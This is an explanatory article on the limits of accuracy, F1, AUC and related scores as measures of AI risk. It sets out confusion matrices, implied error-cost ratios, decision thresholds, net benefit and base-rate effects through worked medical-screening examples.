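# Limits of accuracy, F1 and other single scores as measures of AI risk

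## What accuracy, F1 and risk mean

Developers usually report how well an AI system works as a score on a test. They run the system on cases whose right answers they already know and count how often it is right. Accuracy is the simplest of these scores. F1 is a related score, often used when the thing the system looks for is rare. Risk is an older idea, used in engineering, insurance and finance, that combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be.

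People readily infer a system's risk from its score. A system that scores 99% is sometimes safer than one that scores 98%, but not always. Working out when it is safer takes a few definitions and some arithmetic.

### The confusion matrix and its scores

Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are all calculated from a table of four counts called the confusion matrix. Suppose a system sorts cases into positive (the patient has the disease, the payment is fraudulent) and negative. Testers compare each output with the truth and count the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

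| | System flags the case | System does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN), or miss |
| Truly negative | false positive (FP), or false alarm | true negative (TN) |

The scores are ratios of these cells:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all test cases the system gets right
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that are truly positive
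- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly positive cases that the system flags (doctors call it sensitivity)
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of truly negative cases that the system flags
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of the two. This matters because either one alone is easy to raise. For example, a system that flags every case has perfect recall, but if 1% of cases are positive, its precision is 1%. The ordinary average of the two would be 50.5%, while F1 is about 2%.

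Most classifiers (systems that sort cases into classes) produce a probability for each case rather than a yes or no. Someone then chooses a threshold, and the system flags every case with a probability above it. A lower threshold flags more cases, so recall rises or stays the same and false alarms tend to increase. Every score described above measures a model at one particular threshold.

Now take an invented screening programme with 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The base rate, meaning the share of cases that are truly positive, is therefore 1%. Two models and one very lazy rule produce these results:

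| | Model A | Model B | Never flag anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Misses | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| False alarms | 180 | 50 | 0 |
| True negatives | 9,720 | 9,850 | 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 30.8% | 50.0% | undefined |
| Recall | 80.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0% |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0 |

Model A is right in 80 + 9,720 = 9,800 of 10,000 cases, so its accuracy is 98%. It flags 260 people, 80 of them correctly, so its precision is 80/260. It finds 80 of the 100 sick people, so its recall is 80/100. Its F1 is 160 / (160 + 180 + 20), or 0.44.

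Model B has higher accuracy, precision and F1 than Model A. But it misses 50 sick people, who are sent home, while Model A misses 20. Based on these counts, A and B could even be the same model at two thresholds, in which case B's higher scores would come only from raising the threshold.

The last column is the awkward one. A rule that involves no medicine and no computing, and that finds nobody, ties with Model B on accuracy and beats Model A by a full percentage point. Statisticians call this the accuracy paradox. There is nothing paradoxical in the algebra, since accuracy is a weighted average:

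accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

With a base rate of 1%, recall has a weight of one hundredth in accuracy, so going from finding no sick people to finding all of them adds only one percentage point. The other 99 points depend on classifying healthy people correctly, which a rule that never flags anyone does perfectly.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses a skin cancer app whose makers advertised "99.8% accuracy" at detecting melanoma. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could come close to the same figure. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) tested seven models on forecasting whether an AI agent's coming actions would break a safety rule. It found that a model could have fairly high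 accuracy but weak recall of the risky cases, because most recorded actions were harmless.

F1 avoids this problem because its formula leaves out true negatives, so the never-flag rule scores zero. But F1 depends on which class the tester labels "positive". Model B has an F1 of 0.50 when sick people are the positive class. If healthy people are the positive class instead, the same 10,000 outputs give an F1 of 19,700 / 19,800, or 0.995. A reader who sees an F1 of 0.99 in a product sheet therefore needs to know which class it refers to.

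### Risk as risk managers define it

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk" when the society was new. After four years, the committee gave up and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it clearly.

For AI, a natural choice is the definition in the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework's chapter *Framing Risk* (NIST, 2023), which adapts its wording from ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, defines risk as a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and the size of the event's consequences. Consequences may be good or bad. When they are bad, risk depends on how likely the event is and how much it would harm individuals, organisations, societies or the natural environment. NIST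 (2026) has since released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI stands for super intelligence), for public comment.

Applying NIST's definition requires two more terms: severity, which is how much harm one error or event causes, and exposure, which is how many times, and on how many people, a system is used. The definition doesn't list exposure separately, but exposure affects the likelihood of an event. If an error has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each use, independently of other uses, the chance that it occurs at least once is about 1% in 100 uses and about 63% in 10,000 uses.

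Exposure can also outweigh a difference in scores. Suppose a small clinic runs Model A on 10,000 people and a national programme runs Model B on a million, both with the same mix of patients as the test. Model A misses 20 sick people and Model B misses 5,000, even though B has the higher accuracy and F1.

With severity and exposure in hand one can write down expected harm, the sum over kinds of error of frequency times severity. For the screening programme:

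expected harm = number of misses × severity of a miss + number of false alarms × severity of a false alarm

The confusion matrix gives the two counts, at least under test conditions. The two severities have to come from other sources, such as follow-up studies of patients, court awards or doctors' judgement.

Many people would stop there and call expected harm the risk. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two engineers who worked on the safety of nuclear plants, thought that a mistake. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that anyone who asks about a risk is really asking three things:

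1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, how bad would it be?

Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x. The risk is the complete list of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because multiplication hides differences that people care about. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths has the same product as one certain death, but hardly anybody regards the two as the same. They preferred to speak of probability *and* consequence. Adding up the products over all scenarios gives the average damage, which is useful, but in their words "a single number is not a big enough concept" for risk. The consequence can also have several parts. In Kaplan's later example, a fire or explosion has a likelihood of 0.01%, and the damage is listed as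 $100,000, two injuries, environmental problems and a loss of reputation.

In a 2025 paper for the Hoover Institution, Paté-Cornell still cites their scheme for the rule that a quantitative analysis computes both the probability and the consequences of each failure scenario, and describes risk by the whole probability distribution of outcomes. The paper also allows a narrower definition of risk as the probability that a system fails within a given time. In that sense, an error rate is close to a risk, though it lacks the time frame, which depends on exposure. Under the NIST definition, an error rate provides one component of risk.

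Setting out Model A in Kaplan and Garrick's form shows how much of the list a test can fill in:

| What can happen | How likely is it? | How bad would it be? |
|---|---|---|
| A sick person gets no follow-up | 20 per 10,000 people, in the test | Anything from no effect to an avoidable death |
| A healthy person gets a follow-up examination | 180 per 10,000 people, in the test | Worry, cost, now and then a complication |
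| The clinic buys new scanners and the model starts missing most cases | Not in the test | Many late diagnoses at once |
| Doctors stop examining people whom the model has cleared | Not in the test | Misses that a doctor would once have caught |

The confusion matrix supplies two cells of the middle column and none of the right-hand column. The last two rows are there only because somebody thought of them. Kaplan and Garrick knew that no list of scenarios is ever complete, and that a critic of nuclear power could always say the analysts had overlooked the frightening one. They added a row called "other" and assigned it a probability from the available evidence, including the fact that no such scenario has happened yet. Accuracy has no such row, because a test set contains only the cases its makers put in.

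They also separated risk from hazard, which is the source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but crossing it carries a great risk in a rowboat and a small one in the *Queen Elizabeth*, because the ship is a safeguard. A classifier's wrong output is also a hazard. Model A's recall is 80% regardless of what the clinic does with the scans it clears. If a second doctor reads them all, most of the model's 20 misses may do no harm, but if the clinic discards them unread, no one catches any of the 20.

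### The other meaning of "risk"

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use "risk" for something else, and because they build the systems, both meanings can turn up in the same document. In statistics the risk of a classifier is its average loss. One first chooses a loss function L, a rule that puts a price on each combination of true answer and given answer. The risk of a classifier f is then the expected value of that price over the population the cases come from:

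R(f) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

Here X is a case, f(X) is the classifier's answer and Y is the truth. The most familiar loss is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk is then the probability of a wrong answer, or 1 minus accuracy. Researchers cannot observe the whole population, so they compute the average loss over the data they have and call it the empirical risk. Model A's empirical risk on the screening test is 0.02 and Model B's is 0.01.

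So an engineer can correctly write that Model B has half the risk of Model A, and a hospital manager can read that sentence and believe something about patients that nobody has shown, because the two use the word "risk" with different meanings.

The two meanings can overlap. If the loss function measures the actual harm of each error, in lives or in money, and the average is taken over the people on whom the clinic will use the model, then the statistician's risk is the expected harm per person. Zero-one loss is a convenient way to count mistakes, but it doesn't measure their harm. Below, "risk" has the risk manager's meaning.

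### "This system scores higher, so it is less risky"

Inferring an AI system's risk from its score comes naturally from the way researchers work. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, drawing on earlier critics, point out that evaluation in machine learning mostly serves to compare models, while a decision to deploy one requires a judgement about a particular use. Writers on risk use the same scores too. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025), for example, introduces accuracy and recall for modelling operational risk, roughly the risk of loss from an organisation's own processes and systems, and illustrates them on ten synthetic patients.

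The inference is not foolish. Suppose that every error, whether a miss or a false alarm, does the same amount of harm s, and that the clinic will use the system N times on people like those in the test. Then

expected harm = N × s × (1 − accuracy)

and, for the same N, the system with the higher accuracy must do less harm on average. Put in Model A and Model B, and B does exactly half as much. (F1 does not reduce to a formula like this, because it is not a function of the total number of errors: Model B and the never-flag rule make 100 errors each and score 0.50 and 0.) The conclusion follows, but it leans on five premises, and most published scores come without an argument for any of them.

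- Errors cost the same. Moving from Model A to Model B removes 130 false alarms and adds 30 misses, which accuracy records as 100 fewer errors. Somebody who thinks a late cancer diagnosis much worse than a needless second scan would refuse the trade.

- Use resembles the test. The counts belong to a population in which 1% are sick, photographed with certain equipment and judged at a certain threshold. A clinic that sees only people with symptoms has a different population. NIST warns in general terms that measurements from a laboratory may differ from the risks that emerge in operation.

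- Average harm is enough. The formula above adds up harms as if only the total mattered. Twenty misses scattered over a year and twenty misses in one village on one day give the same total. So do a steady trickle of small losses and a single ruinous one, which is Kaplan and Garrick's complaint about multiplication over again.

- The test is large enough. Ten thousand cases sounds like a lot, and for accuracy it is. But Model B's recall of 50% comes from only 100 sick people, and ordinary sampling error puts the true figure anywhere between about 40% and 60%. A failure that happens once in 50,000 cases will probably not show up at all. Kaplan and Garrick kept two words apart here: a frequency is what one counts in repeated trials, a probability is a degree of confidence given the evidence. A test yields a frequency. A claim about next year's patients needs a probability, with the uncertainty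 about the frequency folded in.

- The score measures the behaviour that causes harm. In screening the link is fairly tight, since a wrong label leads more or less directly to a wrong decision about a patient. It loosens quickly elsewhere. A chatbot's mark on a medical exam has some bearing on whether it will talk a frightened user out of seeing a doctor, but the exam does not contain that conversation.

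Any of these premises can fail while the others hold. A hospital might agree on how serious a missed case is and still have a test set from the wrong country. A failed premise removes the reason for believing the conclusion, but Model B may still be the safer choice. NIST similarly notes that an organisation's inability to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is high or low.

Sometimes two models can be compared without assuming how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose Model C, tested on the same 10,000 people, missed 15 cases and raised 40 false alarms. It would make fewer errors of both kinds than either A or B, so its expected harm on that group would be lower however harmful a miss or a false alarm is. Between A and B, one has fewer misses and the other has fewer false alarms. Choosing between them therefore requires a judgment about how harmful each kind of error is,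 and accuracy and F1 each have such a judgment built in.

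## The error costs assumed by accuracy, F1 and AUC

A single number, k, can express that judgement. It is the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one miss. If doctors think a missed cancer is as bad as 100 needless follow-up examinations, then k = 100. Accuracy, F1 and the other common scores each imply some value of k, or an average over many values, but people who report the scores seldom mention it.

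### Expected harm per case

Dividing the expected harm of a screening programme by the number of people screened gives

expected harm per case = base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate × cost of a false alarm

The miss rate is 1 − recall. The first product is the chance that a person is sick and the system misses it, multiplied by the cost of a miss. The second is the chance that a person is healthy and the system flags them, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. Correct answers do not appear because each cost is measured relative to the correct answer. The cost of a miss is how much worse off a sick person is than if the system had found the disease, and the cost of a false alarm is how much worse off a healthy person is than if the system had left them alone. "Cost" covers any kind of harm, including pain and lost time.

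Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 100. Model A's expected harm per person is then 0.01 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.018 × 1, or about 0.218 units, and Model B's is 0.505. Model B is expected to do more than twice as much harm as Model A, even though it has higher accuracy and F1.

| Cost of a miss (k) | Model A | Model B | Flag everyone | Flag no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 9,900 | 100 |
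| 10 | 380 | 550 | 9,900 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 2,180 | 5,050 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,180 | 50,050 | 9,900 | 100,000 |

A and B do equal harm when 20k + 180 = 50k + 50, or k ≈ 4.3. B does less harm when k is lower, and A does less when k is between 4.3 and about 486. Above that, the clinic would do better to examine everybody.

If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, ranking systems by accuracy also ranks them by expected harm. At any other ratio of harms, the two rankings can disagree. Suppose a miss does k times as much harm as a false alarm, with k above 1, and a change to the system removes m misses and adds n false alarms. If n is between m and k × m, the change lowers both expected harm and accuracy.

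*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives a prostate cancer example in which weighting false alarms and misses equally has odd implications. Untreated cancer may kill, while treatment can cause erectile dysfunction whether or not the man has cancer. If the harm of death is 1 and the harm of the side effect is c, a false alarm does harm c. A miss does harm 1 − c, because treatment would have prevented the death but caused the side effect. The two errors are equally bad only if c is one half, meaning that erectile dysfunction is half as bad as death.

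Researchers still use accuracy. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness and accountability), accuracy was the most common measure, reported in more than half of the papers on binary classifiers. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, cite an older meta-analysis in which about 97% of the reported results were error rates (1 minus accuracy). They also ranked four classification methods on two public datasets by ten measures, and the order changed radically with the measure.

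*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) identifies an error in the costs supplied with a dataset of German loan applicants. The dataset assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. The 1 represents profit the bank missed. But a refusal leaves the bank's money unchanged whoever the applicant is, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. The error doesn't affect a choice between two models on the same applicants, because it adds the same amount to both totals, but it distorts comparisons of totals across different groups of people. In Elkan's example, four customers who borrow and repay leave the bank 8 units better off than a group with one customer of each type (good accepted, good refused, bad accepted and bad refused), but the faulty costs give a difference of 6.

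### The threshold that does the least harm

Suppose a model gives a person a probability p of being sick. Flagging that person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Not flagging has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is the better choice when

p ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1 / (1 + k)

Elkan gave a more general form of this result, in which correct answers can also have costs. When both errors cost the same, the best threshold is 0.5. At k = 100 it is 1/101, or about 1%, so the clinic should recall even people who are almost certainly healthy. In Elkan's illustrative example of card payments, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole sum. The figures imply that the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%.

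Standard learning algorithms are designed to maximise accuracy, and Elkan noted that they therefore use a threshold of 0.5, whether or not anyone chose it. When one class was rare, the decision-tree learning program C4.5 often pruned its tree to a single node that put every case in the common class. In a screening programme, such a tree would never flag anyone.

Elkan advised training the model on the data as they are, then using the costs to set the threshold. Scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, now supports this. Its documentation shows how to tune a threshold to stated gains and costs, and cites Elkan for the problem.

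But the formula needs calibrated probabilities. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 10%, but with that weighting the best threshold on their test data was 6%. ADNEX had underestimated the risk, because the data contained 23% more cancers than its probabilities added up to. Women to whom it gave a 6% chance of cancer were therefore at higher risk than that, on average.

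### The cost ratio that F1 implies

F1 has no cost in its formula, but anyone who picks a threshold to maximise F1 has in effect picked a k. The argument is short. F1 equals 2TP divided by the number of flagged cases plus the number of positive cases. Flagging one more case, with probability p of being positive, adds 2p on average to the top of that fraction and 1 to the bottom. The fraction goes up if 2p is larger than its present value, so it pays to go on flagging for as long as p exceeds half the current F1. At the best threshold, then,

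threshold = F* / 2

where F* is the highest F1 the model can reach. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved this for calibrated models, and *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches it again by calculus.

Setting F*/2 equal to 1 / (1 + k) and solving for k gives

k = (2 − F*) / F*

Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, proved a version that holds for any dataset and any set of classifiers. If the highest F1 in the set is F*, the classifier that achieves it also minimises total cost when a miss costs 1 − F*/2 and a false alarm costs F*/2. They treat in the same way Fβ, a weighted version of F1 that people often use with β = 2 when they care more about recall. For Fβ, a miss costs (1 + β² − F*) / F* times as much as a false alarm, where F* is now the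 highest Fβ.

| Best score the model can reach | k implied by F1 | k implied by F2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 5.25 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 4 |

The implied harm of a miss depends on how good the model is. If a team improves its model's best F1 from 0.5 to 0.8 and resets the threshold to maximise F1 again, the implied harm of a missed cancer halves from 3 false alarms to 1.5, although nothing has changed for the patients to justify this. The team probably doesn't know it has made this change. Using F2 instead raises the implied harm of a miss, but it still varies with the quality of the model.

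The k implied by F1 also has an upper limit. Flagging everyone is always an option, and at a base rate of 1% it gives an F1 of about 0.02, so F* can be no lower than that and k no higher than 100. In the screening programme, a team that tunes for F1 treats a miss as being as bad as 100 false alarms only when its model does no better than flagging everyone. Lipton and colleagues proved that if a model gives every case the same probability, flagging them all maximises F1.

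They saw this when assigning 26,853 subject labels to medical articles. The model had lost the features it needed to predict some rare labels, and thresholds chosen to maximise the average F1 per label led it to assign those labels frequently. They also pointed out that whether a case is flagged depends on the other cases in its batch. A case with probability 0.1 is flagged if it is the most likely positive in its batch. If it is instead among a large number of cases at 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold rises to 1/3 and the case is not flagged. A threshold set from error costs would give the same decision in both batches.

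#### True negatives

Leaving true negatives out of F1 loses no information on a single fixed test, because the number of healthy people is fixed and each one is either a false positive or a true negative. The omission matters when comparing tests with different numbers of healthy people. If 90,000 healthy people were added to the screening test and Model B correctly classified all of them as healthy, its false positive rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.05%, but its F1 would stay at 0.50.

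Hand and colleagues think it is sometimes right that F1 ignores true negatives. A search engine, for example, should not score higher for leaving out millions of irrelevant documents. Van Calster and colleagues reply that in medicine, true negatives are people who were spared an operation. They judged 32 measures by two criteria. A measure had to be "proper", meaning that no model can have a better expected score than one that reports the correct probabilities. It also had to either leave costs out altogether or weigh them correctly. Only F1 failed both criteria. The journal version of their paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, had already called the measure "based on a mistake" and unsuitable in most contexts.

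### AUC and the H-measure

Accuracy and F1 require a threshold, but AUC, the area under the ROC curve, does not. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from its highest value to its lowest. The area under it is 1 for a model that separates the classes perfectly and 0.5 for random guessing. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

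AUC therefore measures ranking. If Models A and B are the same model at two thresholds, they have the same AUC, so a clinic cannot use it to determine whether it will do 2,180 or 5,050 units of harm.

People also use AUC as an overall grade for classifiers when they do not know the costs, on the grounds that it averages over all thresholds. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, objected to that. Hand's argument starts from a reasonable plan. If the cost ratio is uncertain, say how likely each ratio is, find the best threshold for each, work out the expected harm there, and take the average. There is one set of weights for which this average comes out as

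2 × base rate × (1 − base rate) × (1 − AUC)

so that ranking models by AUC is the same as ranking them by average harm. But those weights are the distribution of the model's own scores. Imagine two calibrated models for the same disease, one of which gives most people a probability near 0.1% while the other gives most people about 1%. AUC grades the first mainly on cost ratios around 1,000 to 1 and the second mainly on ratios around 100 to 1. How bad it is to miss a cancer is a fact about cancer, Hand argued, and cannot depend on which model the clinic happens to be testing. Hand compared the practice to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres and declaring the larger number the taller person.

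Hand proposed the H-measure instead, which also averages over possible error costs but fixes the weights in advance for every model. The weights apply to c, the cost of a miss as a share of the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm. By default they follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, which peaks where the two costs are equal. The result is rescaled to run from 0 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect one. Hand admitted that the default was arbitrary and advised researchers who know more about the costs to use their own weights and report the default beside them. The advice matters a good deal for uses like cancer screening, because the default puts nearly half its weight on ratios where neither error is more than twice as bad as the other, and about 0.03% on ratios where a miss is at least 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure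 of classification performance*, later suggested a different default for unbalanced data.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the incoherence comes from Hand's assumption that users always find the best threshold for their costs, which they thought far too optimistic. If instead every cost ratio is equally likely and the user sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case, expected harm falls linearly as AUC rises, and the same assumptions apply to every model. They added that anyone who does want to assume optimal thresholds could already use the area under a "cost curve", which is simpler than H. The curve plots the lowest achievable loss against the relative weight of the two errors.

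The algebra is right on both sides, but they disagree about which user to assume. Hand's user knows the costs by the time the system goes into service and sets the threshold accordingly. Flach's user sets the threshold without considering the costs, so even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4 under their scheme when the classes are balanced. A clinic that believes the cost ratio k is between 50 and 200 resembles neither user, and an average over every possible ratio, even a coherent one, mostly reflects ratios outside the clinic's range.

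Van Calster and colleagues defend AUC more narrowly, as a measure of how well a model separates sick from healthy patients. They see no reason to call it misleading for that purpose and recommend reporting it, but they warn that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. If all of ADNEX's probabilities were divided by 100, its AUC would stay at 0.91, but anyone following the model would advise even the women at highest risk against advanced surgery. Flores and colleagues find a natural use for AUC when a hospital must give a fixed number of intensive-care beds to the patients at highest risk but doesn't know in advance how many beds there will be, since the task is then mostly to rank patients.

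### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Some researchers who distrust accuracy and F1 recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation between the true answers and the system's answers when both are coded as 0 and 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1, when every answer is wrong, through 0 for guessing, to +1, when every answer is right. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) argues that accuracy and F1 can make a system look far too good on unbalanced data, while MCC is high only if the system does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. For example, Model B has an accuracy of 99%, and an F1 of 0.995 if healthy people are the positive class, but its MCC is 0.495 whichever class is positive.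 *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) proposes MCC as the standard measure for binary classification. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of ways to assess clinical AI, also favours MCC for unbalanced data, but reports that the field still has no agreed standard.

The critics' main complaint is about error costs. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) objects that both MCC and F1 treat false positives and false negatives equally, even though missing an intrusion is very different from wasting an hour of an analyst's time. The two counts do enter each formula in the same way, but on a fixed set of cases their effects on the score are not quite equal, because every extra miss also removes a true positive. *A study on cost behaviors of binary classification measures in class-imbalanced problems* (2014) found that MCC in effect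 penalizes errors on the rarer class more heavily, and that the size of the penalty changes with the class balance.

When positive cases are rare and the system clears nearly all the negatives, MCC is close to the square root of precision × recall. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* shows that a score proportional to precision × recall is highest at the threshold where the probability of being positive equals half the precision. By the same steps as for F1, the implied k is about (2 − precision) / precision. One extra miss therefore lowers MCC as much as about 3 extra false alarms at Model B's precision, and about 5.5 at Model A's. MCC shares F1's defect, except that its implied k depends on precision rather than F*. Like F1, it ranks Model B above Model A, but only narrowly (0.495 against 0.489).

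Van Calster and colleagues add that an MCC value is hard to interpret, since it is unclear what a value such as 0.495 means for a patient. Like accuracy and F1, MCC also fails their test of properness at clinically relevant thresholds. It summarises the confusion matrix better than accuracy when one class is rare, and it doesn't change when the positive and negative labels are swapped, but it has no particular advantage as a guide to harm.

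### Net benefit and decision curves

If every score assumes a cost ratio, one remedy is to choose that ratio explicitly. The simplest way is to use the weighted error rate that Hand and colleagues describe, which multiplies misses by one stated weight and false alarms by another. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* proposes a score with an explicit cost ratio for security software. In medicine the usual choice is net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006.

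Net benefit starts from a question that doctors can answer more easily than "what is k?". How likely must the disease be before you would act? Call the answer t. Someone who would operate at a 10% chance of cancer, but not at 9%, accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so for that person k = 9. In general k = (1 − t) / t, which is the formula for the best threshold turned round. Then

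net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

where N is the number of people tested. The unit is true positives. At k = 100, Model A's 80 true positives less 180/100 for its false alarms make 78.2 per 10,000 people, as good as finding 78 sick people with no false alarms at all. Model B gets 49.5, flagging everyone gets 1, and flagging no one gets 0. A perfect system would get 100. Net benefit carries the same information as expected harm, since expected harm per case = cost of a miss × (base rate − net benefit), so for a given t the two always rank systems alike.

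Doctors do not agree on t, so a decision curve plots net benefit for every reasonable t, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. For the ADNEX model, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries settled on a range from 5% to 40%, which means accepting from 19 down to 1.5 unnecessary advanced operations per necessary one. In test data from 894 women with ovarian tumours, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, the model had a higher net benefit than either blanket policy across the whole range, so doctors do not have to agree on a single t to conclude that the model is better than both.

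At t = 10%, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for advanced surgery on everyone. Compared with that policy, the model spares 296 women with benign tumours an unnecessary advanced operation but wrongly assigns 20 women with cancer to the conservative one. At this threshold, nine unnecessary operations count as much as one missed cancer, so the 296 spared operations offset about 33 missed cancers. Subtracting the 20 actually missed leaves a net gain equivalent to about 13 cancers among 894 women. Accuracy rises from 49% to 79%, which makes the gain look much larger.

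Van Calster and colleagues then recalibrated ADNEX to correct its underestimates. Because this raised the predicted probabilities while the threshold stayed the same, recall improved and specificity (the share of healthy cases the model classifies as healthy) got worse. Net benefit either improved or stayed the same. Accuracy, F1 and MCC all fell markedly, so a team using only accuracy would have rejected the better-calibrated model.

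Flores and colleagues object that decision curves evaluate a model at one threshold at a time. If two curves cross, a reader may want an average over the plausible range of thresholds, but average net benefit has no clear meaning, because its unit assigns a true positive the same value even for patients who feel differently about the side effects of treatment. Their alternative builds on the Brier score, the mean squared difference between a model's probabilities and what happened (1 or 0). The Brier score is proportional to expected harm averaged evenly over all values of c from 0 to 1, for a user who sets the threshold from the costs. Critics object that no clinician would consider most of those values, so Flores and colleagues average only over a range that the user states.

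They tested this on tamoxifen, which some women at raised risk of breast cancer take to prevent it. Guidelines have set the threshold at a cancer risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, which correspond to values of k from 59 down to 32. One of their four models, trained with a 2% threshold in mind, had a much worse ordinary Brier score than the other three (0.0415 against 0.0263), but it was the best of the four within the range from 1.66% to 3%. Like decision curves, the method requires someone to name a range of thresholds, which is much easier than choosing a single one.

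Expected harm and net benefit both assume that a model's prediction doesn't affect the patient's outcome. That assumption may fail once doctors act on the predictions. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a prediction model can keep good discrimination and calibration after deployment and still leave patients worse off, through what they call harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will do badly even with treatment, so the doctors withhold treatment and the patient does badly. The prediction is then counted as a true positive in the hospital's records, which raises the model's net benefit.

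## Base rates, groups and conditions that differ from the test

In the examples so far, models A and B have screened a population in which 1% of people have the disease. The rate will be far higher in a clinic that sees only people with symptoms, and lower in a programme for healthy young adults.

### One model at three base rates

Suppose Model A keeps its recall of 80% and its false positive rate of 1.8% in every population, and only the base rate changes. For every 10,000 people screened, the results are:

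| Base rate | True positives | Misses | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 182 | 4.2% | 0.08 | 98.2% |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 180 | 30.8% | 0.44 | 98.0% |
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 164 | 83.0% | 0.81 | 96.4% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, 10 people are sick and the model finds 8 of them. It also raises 182 false alarms among the 9,990 healthy people, so only about one flagged person in 24 is sick. At 10%, the 800 true positives easily outnumber the false alarms. In general,

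precision = base rate × recall / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Accuracy moves the other way, because a higher base rate gives more weight to sick people, whom Model A gets wrong more often.

The same model can have an F1 of 0.08 on one test set and 0.81 on another because their base rates differ, so F1 scores cannot be compared across test sets with different base rates. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, held recall at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%. As the base rate fell from 50% to 0.1%, F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.02 and MCC from 0.70 to 0.07. *Anomaly Detection* (2021), a paper on systems that look for unusual events, describes getting a higher F1 on a hard dataset than on an easy one just by changing the share of anomalies in each.

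Changing the base rate can reverse the ranking of two models. At a base rate of 1%, Model B beats Model A on both accuracy and F1. At 10%, with each model's recall and false positive rate unchanged, Model A has higher accuracy (96.4% against 94.5%) and higher F1 (0.81 against 0.65).

Expected harm can also increase as F1 rises. At higher base rates, Model A has a higher F1 but misses more sick people, because there are more of them. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 100, the model's expected harm per 10,000 people is 382 units at the lowest base rate in the table and 20,164 at the highest.

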